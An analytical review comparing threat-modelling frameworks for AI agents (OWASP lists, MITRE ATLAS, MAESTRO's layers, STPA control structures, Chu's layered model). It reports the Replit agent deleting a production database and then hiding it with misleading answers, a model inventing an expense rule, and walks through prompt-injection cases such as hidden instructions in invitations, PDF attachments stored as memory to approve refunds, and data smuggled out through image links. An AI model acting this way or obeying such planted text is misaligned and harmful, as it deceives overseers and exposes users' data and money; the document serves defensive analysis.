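# Mapping threats to AI agents: layered architectures compared with control structures

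## Why a list of threats needs a drawing of the system

An AI agent is a system in which a language model runs in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. A tool is anything the agent can call, such as a function, an outside service like email, or another agent. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and manage calendars. The access that makes an agent useful also lets it do damage if someone deceives it or it makes a mistake.

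Security organisations publish threat catalogues for AI agents, which list the ways people can attack an agent or an agent can go wrong. To find out what harm a catalogue's entries could cause in a particular deployment, an analyst needs a frame, which is a drawing or table of the system on which to place them. One kind of frame divides the system into architectural layers. Another shows who controls what, and what information each controller gets back.

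### The agent loop

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses a small calendar agent as its example. The agent sorts out scheduling conflicts after each change to the calendar, and it has three tools: one lists events with their details, one changes an event, and one sends an email.

A run starts when the user adds an event. The model plans and requests a call to list the user's events. The software around the model makes that call and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model works from. The model reads the list, finds that the new event overlaps with a meeting with a colleague called Bob, and plans again. It asks the user whether to move the meeting to 3 p.m. The user agrees, and the model calls one tool to change the event and then another to send the email. The loop stops when the model requests no more calls.

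Every tool result joins the context, so it can influence every later choice the model makes. Text written by a stranger, for instance in an invitation, reaches the model by the same route as the user's requests. Some agents also keep a long-term memory, so a result from one session can influence choices in the next.

In the case Doshi and colleagues describe, the new event is an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent's email to coworkers about the rescheduled meeting reveals details of the appointment. Nobody attacks the agent, and it has permission to make every call it makes.

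### What the catalogues contain

The most detailed list written specifically for agents comes from OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security. Version 1.1 of OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) has 17 entries, from T1, Memory Poisoning, to T17, Supply Chain Compromise. Each entry has a number, a name, a description of a few sentences and a set of mitigations. For most entries, OWASP adds short attack scenarios and explains how the threat relates to its older list for language-model applications. Readers find the entries that concern them by answering six questions, such as whether the agent relies on stored memory and whether it acts through tools. The answers already form a very basic description of the system.

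OWASP released a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026, in December 2025, and says more than 100 people contributed to it (OWASP, 2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) cites a real incident or published exploit for six of the ten entries.

| Entry | What happens | Case named at launch |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden text in an email or document turns the agent towards an attacker's aim | EchoLeak |
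| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent does harm with tools it has permission to use | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with credentials or authority it should not have | – |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside tool, prompt or agent brings in malicious logic at run time | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code | AutoGPT |
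| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | False content in memory steers later tasks | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents | – |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through linked agents | – |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident but misleading explanation leads a person to approve a harmful action | – |
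| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its intended function and acts harmfully | Replit |

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a larger catalogue called ATLAS. Release 2026.07 of *ATLAS* (2026) groups attack techniques under 16 tactics, which are adversaries' goals, such as initial access, persistence or exfiltration (getting data out). Each entry describes a technique, lists the kinds of system it applies to (predictive, generative or agentic AI, or the enterprise around them) and grades its maturity as feasible, demonstrated or realized. The entry also links to the matching technique, if there is one, in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks.

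ATLAS is growing quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports a move to monthly releases and a project that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and widened coverage of agents. This growth has made some earlier criticism out of date. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) rated ATLAS "No" and OWASP "Partial" for coverage of tools and multiple agents. It also introduced a rival framework, which it rated "Yes" on all seven of the report's criteria.

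A longer list of threats would not show what a given threat could do to a given company, because that depends on the company's system, which the list does not describe. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of documented agent failures, assigns at least one OWASP Top 10 code to each of the 451 records within the Top 10's scope. This is good evidence that the ten entries cover the known mechanisms. The registry uses the codes as an index of mechanisms and states that they do not measure severity or real-world risk.

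The entries overlap even when the list is used only as an index. Two OWASP documents from the same month, a 17-entry taxonomy and the launch post for its Top 10, classify the same incidents differently. In 2025 an attacker slipped a destructive prompt into an update of Amazon's coding agent, Q. The taxonomy lists this case under supply chain compromise, while the launch post lists it under tool misuse. A coding agent at the software company Replit deleted a production database and then hid what it had done. That incident is under supply chain in the taxonomy and under rogue agents in the Top 10. Each label is plausible because an incident involves several events, and each label fits a different one.

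### Threat, vulnerability, hazard and loss

Security and safety engineers use different words for the links in such a chain, and mixing them up causes much confusion. In security, a threat is something that could start the harm, typically an attacker's action, and a vulnerability is the weakness that lets it work. Safety engineers start with the loss, an outcome that the people affected regard as unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that, in bad enough conditions, leads to a loss. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, counts property damage, pollution and mission failure as losses, along with death and injury.

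Suppose someone sends the calendar agent's user an invitation with a hidden instruction to copy the day's other appointments into the next email. The hidden instruction is the threat. The vulnerability is that the agent treats text inside an event as a command, with no check on what it then sends. The hazard is an outgoing email that contains private details and is addressed to people who have no right to them. If a recipient reads and understands the email, the loss is the user's privacy.

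In Doshi and colleagues' case, the hazard and the loss are the same, but they result from the agent's own mistake, with no attacker involved. An analyst who started from the hidden instruction and blocked it would have left the user just as exposed to that mistake.

The catalogues do not treat such cases consistently. Each of the 16 tactic descriptions in ATLAS opens with the adversary, so an unprovoked leak does not fit naturally there. OWASP's taxonomy has an entry for misaligned and deceptive behaviour. Its summary table describes this behaviour as arising without direct malicious input, but the longer description begins with attackers. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, counts accidental harm to users as a separate risk alongside attacks.

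### One entry, many outcomes

A single entry in a threat catalogue can cover very different harms. OWASP defines "tool misuse" as manipulating an agent into abusing tools that it has permission to use. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker tricks a booking system into reserving 500 seats instead of one, and the business loses money. In another, a customer-service agent extracts and emails out the records of valuable customers. In a third, a document-processing agent mass-produces malicious files for a phishing campaign whose victims are strangers to the company. The harm depends on which tools the agent can use and whom their use affects.

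*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) models one deployment, in which a lone developer runs a booking platform with the help of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that can run shell commands, handle files, browse the web and send messages. A malicious customer sends a support email with hidden instructions in an attachment, hoping to obtain other customers' records. To succeed, the customer has to both redirect the agent and get the data out.

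Their method scores risk as likelihood times impact. For each objective they take the easiest route open to the attacker, and then they take the lowest of those values, because the attack fails if any one objective fails:

likelihood = min over objectives (max over routes to that objective)

With OpenClaw's default settings, the scenario scored 9, or "Very High". Running the agent's shell commands in a sealed container with no network access left the score at 9, because the messaging tool runs outside the container. The agent could still email the records, or hide them in the address of an image that the developer's Telegram app would fetch automatically. Only a list of approved email recipients, together with a filter on links in the agent's replies, lowered the score to 3, or "Moderate".

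The likelihood of redirecting the agent stayed equally high in every configuration, even the safest, because the agent's job is to read customers' emails. The scores deserve only modest trust because they combine coarse expert ratings of a single modelled deployment. The explanation for the result is more reliable, since the result depended on which program runs inside the container and which runs outside. No general catalogue of threats could include that fact about this system.

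Van hamme and colleagues also examined a case where harm occurs without an attacker. The developer makes a routine request, and the model writes a database command without the condition that limits it to certain rows. The command corrupts customers' bookings and sets off mistaken refunds. Giving the agent read-only access to the database removes the danger, but the agent can then no longer update anything.

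The catalogues are still useful. Van hamme and colleagues consulted several, including OWASP's and MITRE's, for techniques an attacker might try, then used a data flow diagram to find where each technique could enter the system. MITRE (2026) similarly matched OpenClaw's weaknesses to ATLAS techniques and drew the flow of the attacks to find the steps adversaries depend on. OWASP's taxonomy also includes a generic drawing of an agent, which it calls the canvas for threat models. People agree, then, that a drawing is needed, but they disagree about what it should contain.

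### Two frames and two tests

The layered view starts from a reference architecture, a generic description of an agent system's parts, arranged in layers. The best-known version for agents is MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It sorts threats by the layer in which they arise, so poisoned records belong with the data and a badly configured container belongs with the infrastructure. This suits companies because different teams usually own different layers, and each team can see which threats it must handle. OWASP recommends that practitioners consider MAESTRO, but it chose not to base its own taxonomy on any one method, partly because methods can put off newcomers.

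The control view comes from safety engineering, where aviation and other high-risk industries use System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. The standard guide is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). STPA's drawing, called a control structure, shows controllers, the processes they control, the commands that go down (control actions) and the information that comes back up (feedback). A controller can be a person, a team, a computer program or an agent (*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, 2025). In this view, harm comes from inadequate control and can occur even when every component works as designed. The calendar agent would appear below its user and above the calendar and the email system. If nobody shows the user the outgoing email, the diagram has no arrow from the email system back to the user.

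Two questions reveal what each frame is good for. Both are about what the frame itself shows an analyst, because a clever enough analyst can find almost anything with almost any drawing.

**Does the frame show feedback paths?** A feedback path is a route by which effects return to a decision-maker. An agent has many of them, because each result feeds the next decision. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes an attack in which crafted text enters the long-term memory of Google's Gemini and distorts its answers weeks later. In another of its examples, a security agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and other agents accept the alarm and shut down parts of the network. The decision-maker can also be a person. At Replit, the agent gave misleading answers after it had deleted the database, so the people who could have stepped in had false information.

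**Does the frame show when giving or withholding a command is dangerous?** STPA calls both unsafe control actions. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sorts them by whether the hazard comes from giving a command, not giving it, giving it too early, too late or out of order, or stopping it too soon. OWASP's scenarios for tool misuse are nearly all about commands that the agent should not have given. The calendar agent can also fail by not giving a command. Doshi and colleagues require it to keep private details out of its emails and to notify every attendee promptly whenever it moves an event. Revealing the appointment in an email would harm the user, and failing to send the email would leave Bob waiting in an empty meeting room at noon.

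## MAESTRO: sorting threats by architectural layer

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) divides an agent system into seven layers and lists the threats to each one. Ken Huang introduced it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025), published on the Cloud Security Alliance's website. Huang co-chairs the Alliance's AI safety working groups and has contributed to OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications, which may help explain why the two organisations' documents fit together so easily.

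### What the older methods leave out

Huang reviews six threat-modelling methods that predate AI agents. The best known is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in the 1990s. An analyst using it looks for six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. PASTA has seven stages, which run from a company's objectives to simulated attacks, and it ranks threats by the damage they would do to the business. LINDDUN concentrates on privacy. Huang finds something worth keeping in each of the six methods but argues that all need additions to suit agents.

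One gap in the older methods is autonomy. An agent makes its own decisions, so an analyst cannot list in advance everything it will do, and its goal can diverge from what its owner wanted. Huang's example is a corrupted stock-trading agent that maximises losses. The older methods also give little guidance on attacks against machine learning, such as poisoning a self-driving car's training data so that it misreads stop signs, or copying a model by sending it many queries. They barely cover interactions between agents. Trading agents, for example, might secretly coordinate to move prices, or compete for resources and cause unintended harm.

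Poisoned training data arguably falls under STRIDE's tampering category, and Huang accepts that STRIDE catches data tampering. The disagreement is then about what an analyst will remember to check. An analyst prompted only by the word "tampering" may check the customer database and never think of the training set.

Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025) chose MAESTRO for nearly the opposite reason in *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*. They describe STRIDE-based methods as concentrating on data poisoning, backdoors and similar attacks on models, which are the attacks Huang thinks STRIDE doesn't cover. They wanted a method that also covered attacks through ordinary web content, such as a page that tricks a browsing agent into giving away a password. How much STRIDE leaves out seems to depend on which adaptation of it an analyst starts from.

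*Taking Maestro in Stride*, from the security-testing firm Bishop Fox, argues that STRIDE works well when each part of a system has a fixed role as a process, data store, data flow or actor, but an agent can be all four. One part of a company may treat the agent as a trusted insider, while another should treat it as a potentially malicious outsider.

Bishop Fox's example is an agent that books business flights. In its simplest form, the agent only looks up approved vendors and employees' travel profiles. Replacing it with an ordinary program would hardly change the threats, so STRIDE is enough. Later the agent gains access to vendors' booking systems and the company's approval process, and can buy tickets. At that point the firm recommends going through MAESTRO's layers, though it keeps STRIDE for the wider picture of actors and trust boundaries (the points where data passes between parts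 of a system that deserve different levels of trust).

### The seven layers

Huang numbers the layers from the model upwards.

| Layer | What belongs there | Some of its threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation Models | The language model or other core model | Inputs crafted to fool the model; theft of the model through queries; hidden triggers inside it |
| 2. Data Operations | Databases, document stores and the pipelines that fetch material for the model | Data poisoning; theft of stored data; malicious content in a retrieval pipeline |
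| 3. Agent Frameworks | The toolkits that developers use to build agents | Malicious code in a library; code injection through unchecked input |
| 4. Deployment and Infrastructure | The cloud services or company machines that run the agent | Malicious code in a container; tampering with set-up scripts; hijacking machines to mine cryptocurrency |
| 5. Evaluation and Observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | Rigged benchmarks; false monitoring data that hides an incident; private data leaking through logs |
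| 6. Security and Compliance | Security and compliance controls, including AI agents that do security work | Poisoning a security agent's data; evading the agent; breaches of privacy rules |
| 7. Agent Ecosystem | The applications, users and other agents that an agent deals with | Impersonation of an agent; tool misuse; goal manipulation |

The lists contain 50 threats, with 13 in the Agent Ecosystem layer and six or seven in each of the others. Some threats recur, such as denial of service, which appears in four layers because an attacker can overload a database, a framework's interface, a server or a monitoring system. Since a different person has to restore each of these, the repetition makes some sense in a layered list, though it would look like padding in a flat one.

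Unlike the other layers, Security and Compliance is "vertical", meaning that it cuts across all of them. Despite the layer's broad name, all seven of its threats concern AI agents that do security work, so a mistake such as giving a booking agent too many permissions doesn't clearly fit any of them.

The parts of a real system are usually easy to assign to the lowest layers. For browsing agents, which operate websites on a user's behalf, Mudryi and colleagues put the language model and the component that interprets screenshots in layer 1, and page text, cookies and saved screenshots in layer 2. They then examined Browser Use, a popular open-source agent, and found that malicious web content could take over the agent and steal credentials. They had full access to the code, though, so they may have found the flaw without using the layers.

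### From one layer to the next

The procedure has six steps. The analyst breaks the system down into the seven layers, noting each agent's capabilities and purpose, then goes through each layer's threats and adapts them to the system. The analyst next looks for cross-layer threats, which start in one layer and do harm in another, then rates every threat by likelihood and impact, plans defences against the most serious ones, and puts those defences in place. The last step is ongoing because the threat model needs updating as the system changes.

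The cross-layer search makes MAESTRO more than a way to classify threats. Huang describes an attacker who exploits a weakness in a container (layer 4), reaches a running agent, and plants malicious data in the agent's data store (layer 2). The next model update uses that data, which corrupts the model (layer 1). Different teams may own the container, the data store and the model, and the team that notices the corrupted model has no particular reason to suspect a container.

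Huang names five kinds of cross-layer threat:

- **Supply chain attacks.** A compromised component in one layer, such as a library, affects the others.
- **Lateral movement.** An attacker who gets into one layer uses that access to reach another.
- **Privilege escalation.** An attacker or an agent gains unauthorised privileges in one layer and uses them elsewhere.
- **Data leakage.** Sensitive data from one layer becomes visible through another.
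- **Goal misalignment cascades.** Poisoned data gives one agent the wrong goal, and the error spreads to other agents that deal with it.

The categories are broad, and supply chain attacks and lateral movement also appear in the lists for single layers. The analyst can use them to consider, for each pair of layers, how a failure in one would affect the other. Following the same logic, Huang recommends securing communication between layers, monitoring the whole system, and planning responses to incidents that involve several layers.

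The code scanner TITO reads a company's code and reports likely threats, originally using a variant of STRIDE. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, it would flag a database query as open to attack but miss where the query's contents came from. A user's input had passed into a language model's tool call and then into the query, crossing three trust boundaries with no check at any of them. The scanner's developers then added MAESTRO's layers to its classification, and they credit the change with exposing this kind of chain. Huang co-wrote the article, so it comes from an interested party, but the gap it describes is specific and believable.

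### Where a threat lands

MAESTRO places tool misuse and goal manipulation in the Agent Ecosystem layer, although an attacker may cause them through a poisoned document in layer 2 or a weakness of the model in layer 1. Huang seems to have placed them where the agent interacts with the outside world and the damage becomes visible.

Prompt injection is among the most discussed attacks on agents, but it does not appear by name in any of the seven lists. In this attack, someone writes text that a model will take as an instruction, like the hidden command in the calendar invitation. Huang covers it in a separate set of eight architecture patterns, under "Unconstrained Conversational Autonomy", which describes a chatbot that accepts almost any input. Another pattern is a hierarchy of agents, where an attacker who captures an agent near the top can command the ones below it. An analyst who read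 only the layers would have to reach prompt injection through a more general entry, such as input validation attacks in layer 3.

Later users have put it in different layers. Bishop Fox puts it in layer 7 and gives the example of a flight vendor's website that returns a response telling the booking agent to ignore approval steps. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) puts direct prompt injection in layer 1. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, explicitly limits layer 1 to threats that depend on how the model behaves, so an attack that exploits the model's response to poisoned context goes there. If the attacker instead alters a tool's description, the threat can fall in layer 7, 3 or 2, depending on which object the change affects.

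Permission problems are similarly hard to assign to a single layer. Bishop Fox lists an over-privileged booking agent under layer 6, but later in the same article it calls the agent's unnecessary write access to the approval database a layer 4 issue.

This ambiguity is more a nuisance than a serious flaw for a single company, since any team could write its own sorting rule, as *Beyond the Mandate* does in a few sentences. It is a bigger problem for comparisons between companies, because a count of "layer 1 threats" means little if two analysts would assign the same attack to different layers. Another remedy is to put an entry in several layers. Agentic Threat Modeling, an open-source playbook for applying MAESTRO, assigns OWASP's older supply-chain entry for language-model applications to layers 2, 3 and 7. The problem takes a different form in each layer: poisoned training data, a malicious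 plugin or an untrustworthy outside service.

### An expense agent, layer by layer

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) uses MAESTRO's layers to apply the organisation's threat taxonomy to multi-agent systems. The simplest of its three case studies covers an agent that handles employees' expense claims. Agentic Threat Modeling's *Case Studies*, which draws on the guide, describes all three as plausible scenarios built from common designs, not as real incidents.

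The expense agent reads a claim, looks up the company's policy and uses tools to approve or reject the payment. It finds the policy with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a store of documents for passages close in meaning to the question and adds them to the model's context. A human reviewer checks a sample of the decisions.

The model belongs to layer 1, the document store to layer 2, and the approval tools and the workflow around them to layer 3. The reviewer's spot checks and the audit log belong to layer 5, and the software that applies each department's spending rules belongs to layer 6. *Multi Agentic System Threat Modeling*, a summary of the method by the consultancy Elevate Consult, instead counts human oversight as part of layer 7.

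Each part can fail in its own ways. The model may approve a receipt once and flag the same receipt the next time. The document store may still hold an old policy after the company has changed the rules, or an employee may word a claim so that the search returns a more generous passage than it should. A flaw in the workflow may let the agent gather data and approve the claim without validating anything. Someone may leave the password for the agent's account in a code repository. A compromised agent may delete a few chosen entries from the audit log, which looks much less suspicious than an empty log. The rules software may apply a default policy to a person whose department has a stricter one.

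The playbook numbers these threats T16 to T24, with a few gaps, to extend OWASP's original 15. The project assigned these numbers itself, and they already conflict with OWASP's. T17 is the outdated policy in the playbook but supply chain compromise in version 1.1 of OWASP's taxonomy. Using the threats' names avoids this confusion when combining the two lists.

Agentic Threat Modeling's *Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios* then follows one failure through three layers. The company requires receipts for all expenses over $25. While working on a claim, the model invents a rule, with its own section number, that expenses under $1,000 need no receipt and qualify for automatic approval. The agent saves its working notes, which feed back into the document store. When the next claim arrives, for $950 with no receipt, the search returns the invented rule because it closely matches the question. Nothing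 marks the rule as the model's own writing, so the agent approves the claim and the company pays it.

Separate reviews of each layer could all miss this. Someone reviewing the model would note that models sometimes make things up and recommend checking outputs. Someone reviewing the document store would protect it against outsiders but probably not consider the company's own model a source of bad data. Someone reviewing the agent framework would find a correct call to the right tool with valid parameters. The person doing spot checks would see an approval with a policy reference attached.

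Testing is also a weak safeguard. The playbook gives the hypothetical example of a model that gets the policy right 99 times and wrong once. At that rate, 50 test runs would miss the error about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61). But once the false rule is in the store, the error can recur whenever someone files a similar claim.

The playbook goes too far when it states that no single-layer analysis would have discovered the whole chain. A careful reviewer of the document store might well ask what writes to it, and the answer would expose the problem. The scenario was also built to support that claim, so it illustrates the method without testing it. Still, it realistically shows how work gets divided, and each specialist in it does a competent job.

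The case also answers the complaint that security methods only look for attackers, since it involves no attacker. Huang's list for layer 1 would not have been enough, because it has no entry for a model that makes something up. The playbook covers this with four risk factors to consider at every layer: the model's tendency to give different answers to the same input, the agent's freedom to act without approval, its identity and credentials, and its communication with other agents.

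The playbook's claim that a human who had to approve every expense would catch the invented rule on first use is shaky. Another of its seven cross-layer patterns describes an agent that produces so many decisions that reviewers stop reading and approve everything. Labeling text by its origin, so that the search never returns the model's notes as company policy, would be a more reliable fix. The playbook points out that the store doesn't track where text came from. It also advises companies to enforce important limits outside the model, because a model can't be relied on to follow its instructions.

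Permissions can also go wrong between layers even when every login works properly. An employee logs in with limited rights (layer 6) and asks the agent for something. The agent acts through its own service account, which has wider rights (layer 3). The outside system trusts that account (layer 7), so the employee gets something the company never authorised. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

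OWASP's guide also covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools, and agents that trade cryptocurrency. In the cryptocurrency case, several agents respond independently to the same market signals and together crash a token's price. An academic follow-up, *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025), focuses on risks of this kind, where no single agent misbehaves, and tries to anticipate failures that nobody has yet observed.

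### Version 2 and its control plane

The Cloud Security Alliance released *MAESTRO v2* (2026) for open peer review on 22 June 2026. It expands the seven layers to ten and groups them in three operational domains. Several layers now cut across the others, up from one in version 1, and they cover governance, safety, monitoring and identity management. The Alliance justifies the change by arguing that a compromised agent behaves like a malicious insider with valid credentials who works at machine speed.

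The ten layers match a reference architecture that the Alliance released on the same day. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026) names the three domains:

- Infrastructure, Intelligence, and Knowledge (layers 1–3)
- Agency, Environment, and Execution (layers 4–7)
- Governance and Accountability (layers 8–10)

The architecture paper also maps the layers to OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications and to the Alliance's catalogue of security controls, so a company could start from an OWASP entry and look up the controls that address it. At the end of November 2026, the Alliance's website listed the paper as unavailable. Published applications have been slow to switch from the original seven layers, and *Beyond the Mandate*, from August 2026, still uses them.

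According to the Alliance, the cross-cutting layers in version 2 enforce a centralised "Trust Control Plane". The phrase comes from computer networking, where the control plane decides where traffic should go and the data plane carries it. The Alliance's wider programme uses a similar term, the Agentic Control Plane. *Securing the Agentic Control Plane*, an Alliance paper that has been peer reviewed and awaits final release, defines this as all the control surfaces across the ten layers that together let an agent's owner keep authority over it, and states that it is not a single product, layer or service. When the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) launched a foundation devoted to the subject, it described the job as governing agents' identity, authorisation, orchestration, runtime behaviour and trust assurance. The Alliance's summaries do not make clear how this distributed control plane relates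 to the centralised one in MAESTRO v2.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) describes a stack in which MAESTRO only identifies risks and a separate trust framework supplies the controls. Under that framework, an agent gains autonomy as it proves reliable, moving through four grades from Intern to Principal.

Version 2's vocabulary is now close to STPA's, but a control plane in the Alliance's sense is a set of governance functions, while STPA's control structure is a diagram. A company could have all the functions and still lack the diagram. In the calendar example, an identity service could give the agent its credentials, an authorisation service could permit it to send email, and a monitoring service could record every message. These services don't determine whether the user sees the email before it goes out, or could stop it. An analyst could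 build a control structure from the Alliance's functions, since they start from an owner who needs authority over an agent, but would still have to supply the diagram's arrows.

### The practical case for layers

Much of MAESTRO's appeal is that people can start using it quickly. Agentic Threat Modeling's *Templates* include a table with the seven layers down the side and blank cells for the system's components. The playbook offers a minimum version with a target time of 30 minutes, though a newcomer with a complicated system may well need longer. The full process expands Huang's six steps to ten phases, adding work on business context, likely attackers and the risk that remains after the defences are in place. A user can also open the playbook in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can then ask questions about the system and draft the threat list for a person to review.

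Agentic Threat Modeling's *Overview* argues that a checklist by layer also gives security engineers knowledge of AI they may lack, and AI engineers a systematic way to look for threats without deep training in security. It advises against using MAESTRO for a simple call to a language model with no tools, memory or autonomy, because the effort would outweigh the benefit.

Uptake of MAESTRO has been good for a method that began as a blog post. Researchers have applied it to browsing agents and payment protocols, and *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025), which Huang co-wrote, applies it to Google's protocol for communication between agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that NVIDIA's safety and security framework for agents draws heavily on OWASP's agentic threat modelling guide. This popularity shows that people find the layers convenient, which is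 an advantage when many companies do no threat modelling at all, but it is weaker evidence that the layers help people find more threats. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) cites work on NetMoniAI, a network-monitoring system, in which MAESTRO-style defences helped to detect problems sooner, but it adds that such evaluations remain specific to one system.

The best practical argument for sorting threats by layer is that it divides the work between suppliers as well as between a company's own teams. When an agent causes harm, responsibility can be spread over the model's provider, the framework's developer, the maker of a tool, the company that deployed the agent and the user who gave it the task. Several of these correspond roughly to layers. A company that buys its model from one supplier and rents its servers from another can send each the relevant part of the threat list.

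Sorting threats by layer also shows when a design change moves defensive work to a different layer. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* compares two ways of using MCP. In the usual design, the model calls tools one at a time, and the main worry is prompt injection at layer 1, so defenders concentrate on filtering inputs. In the newer design, the model writes a program that calls the tools, and text from an untrusted outside service can end up in code that runs. The main concerns move to layers 3 and 6, and most of the defensive work moves to layer 4, where defenders have to isolate the running code and monitor it. A company that adopts the newer design but keeps its security budget on prompt filtering will underfund that isolation and monitoring.

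## The argument that each layer needs its own defence

Moving a security budget from one layer to another makes sense only if a strong defence in one layer can't make up for a missing defence in another. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) tries to prove that it can't. The proof uses a new scheme, the Layered Attack Surface Model (LASM), which has seven layers, like MAESTRO, but divides an agent differently.

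### Seven layers and two conditions

Chu starts from what an agent takes on trust at each layer, since that trust is what an attacker exploits.

| Layer | What the agent trusts | Example of an attack | Example of a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation | The trained model | A hidden backdoor in the model | Training against known attacks |
| 2. Cognitive | Its own reasoning | A false premise that hijacks a plan | Checking plans before the agent acts |
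| 3. Memory | Whatever a search of memory returns | Memory poisoning | Recording where each entry came from |
| 4. Tool Execution | Tool results, as facts about the world | Instructions hidden in a web page | Isolating tools and limiting permissions |
| 5. Coordination | Messages from other agents, according to their rank | A malicious prompt that spreads from agent to agent | Authenticating agents |
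| 6. Ecosystem | Installed tools, packages and models | A malicious tool server | Signed code |
| 7. Governance | Logs, as a true record of what the agent intended | Harm that nobody can trace to a cause | Long-term monitoring of behaviour |

Two attack surfaces count as separate layers if and only if they meet two conditions. First, their trust boundaries must be independent, so that someone watching one boundary can't detect an attack on the other without extra instruments. Second, they must need different controls, so that a control that works at one doesn't apply to the other. For example, software that checks the format of tool results can't recognise a poisoned entry in a memory store that holds text as lists of numbers. MAESTRO has no comparable test, because Huang divides a system by its components and doesn't ask whether one control could serve two layers.

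### The proof

Chu gives each layer *i* its own kind of data, written R_i, in which attackers build their attacks and defenders look for them. No two layers share data, so R_i ∩ R_j = ∅ whenever i ≠ j.

The theorem concerns a defence *d* at layer *i* and an attack *a* at a different layer *j*. The defence is "pure", meaning that its alerts depend only on data from R_i. The attack is "localised", meaning that its payload appears only in R_j and leaves the data at every other layer statistically unchanged. Then:

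Pr(d alerts | a) = Pr(d alerts | no attack)

The defence reads data X_i, which has the same distribution whether or not the attack takes place, because the attack is localised. Because the defence is pure, its alert is a fixed function of X_i, so it raises alerts at the same rate in both cases. For example, a filter that raises false alerts in 2% of ordinary sessions will also raise alerts in 2% of attacked sessions, so the defender learns nothing about this attack from an alert.

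Some real attacks come close to these conditions. A malicious tool server can hide instructions in a tool's description, which the agent loads before the user types anything. A filter on the user's messages doesn't check the description, so improving that filter won't stop the attack.

### What the assumptions leave out

The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that the attack is localised. Disjoint data would not be enough, because two sets of records can have no entries in common and still affect each other. For instance, a fraudulent entry in a company's payroll will eventually show up in its bank statement. In the main text, Chu infers "no observable change" directly from "no shared data". The formal version in the appendix avoids this inference by making the absence of change part of the definition of a localised attack, so the proof no longer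 needs the layers to be disjoint.

The assumption rarely holds for long in an agent, because poisoned memory usually does harm by changing what the agent does. Once the poisoned memory changes a tool call, the data at the tool layer has changed too, and the theorem no longer applies. Chu explicitly excludes payloads that span layers, defences that read several kinds of data, and effects that the agent carries from one layer to another, the last of which covers much of what agents do.

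Chu's own example of an attack through several layers shows the problem. A customer sends a help-desk agent a complaint about a missing refund, with a PDF attached. The PDF contains an instruction in tiny text for the agent to remember that it should approve this customer's refunds above $500 without verification. The agent saves the instruction in its long-term memory. Six weeks later it retrieves the instruction and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. The instruction enters through the tool layer, stays in the memory layer and then triggers a payment through the tool layer. If the agent passes the case to a separate billing agent, the instruction reaches the coordination layer too.

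A fixed rule that a person must approve any refund above $500 would stop this attack, even though the rule works at the tool layer and the instruction was stored in memory. Chu's shorter statement of the result covers defences that "detect or block" an attack, while the formal theorem covers only alerts. The difference matters here because the rule would block the attack without needing to detect it.

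Chu reasonably replies that each step can look ordinary. The first session's log shows a routine complaint and the second shows a routine refund, so a monitor that looks for unusual events may miss both. An attack that crosses several layers gives defenders more chances to catch it, but how many of those chances they use depends on the quality of their defences, which a theorem about layers can't determine. The result is most useful as a claim about early detection, because while a payload is still dormant, only a defence that reads the data containing it can find it.

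The seven layers probably aren't disjoint, either. Model weights appear in both the Foundation and Ecosystem layers, and backdoored models appear in those two and the Cognitive layer. Chu sometimes describes the first layer's data as the model's weights and sometimes as tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Retrieved memories, tool results and messages from other agents become tokens before a language model can use them. If tokens belong to the first layer, it shares data with nearly every other layer. Chu concedes in discussing the help-desk case that the memory and tool layers are not independent.

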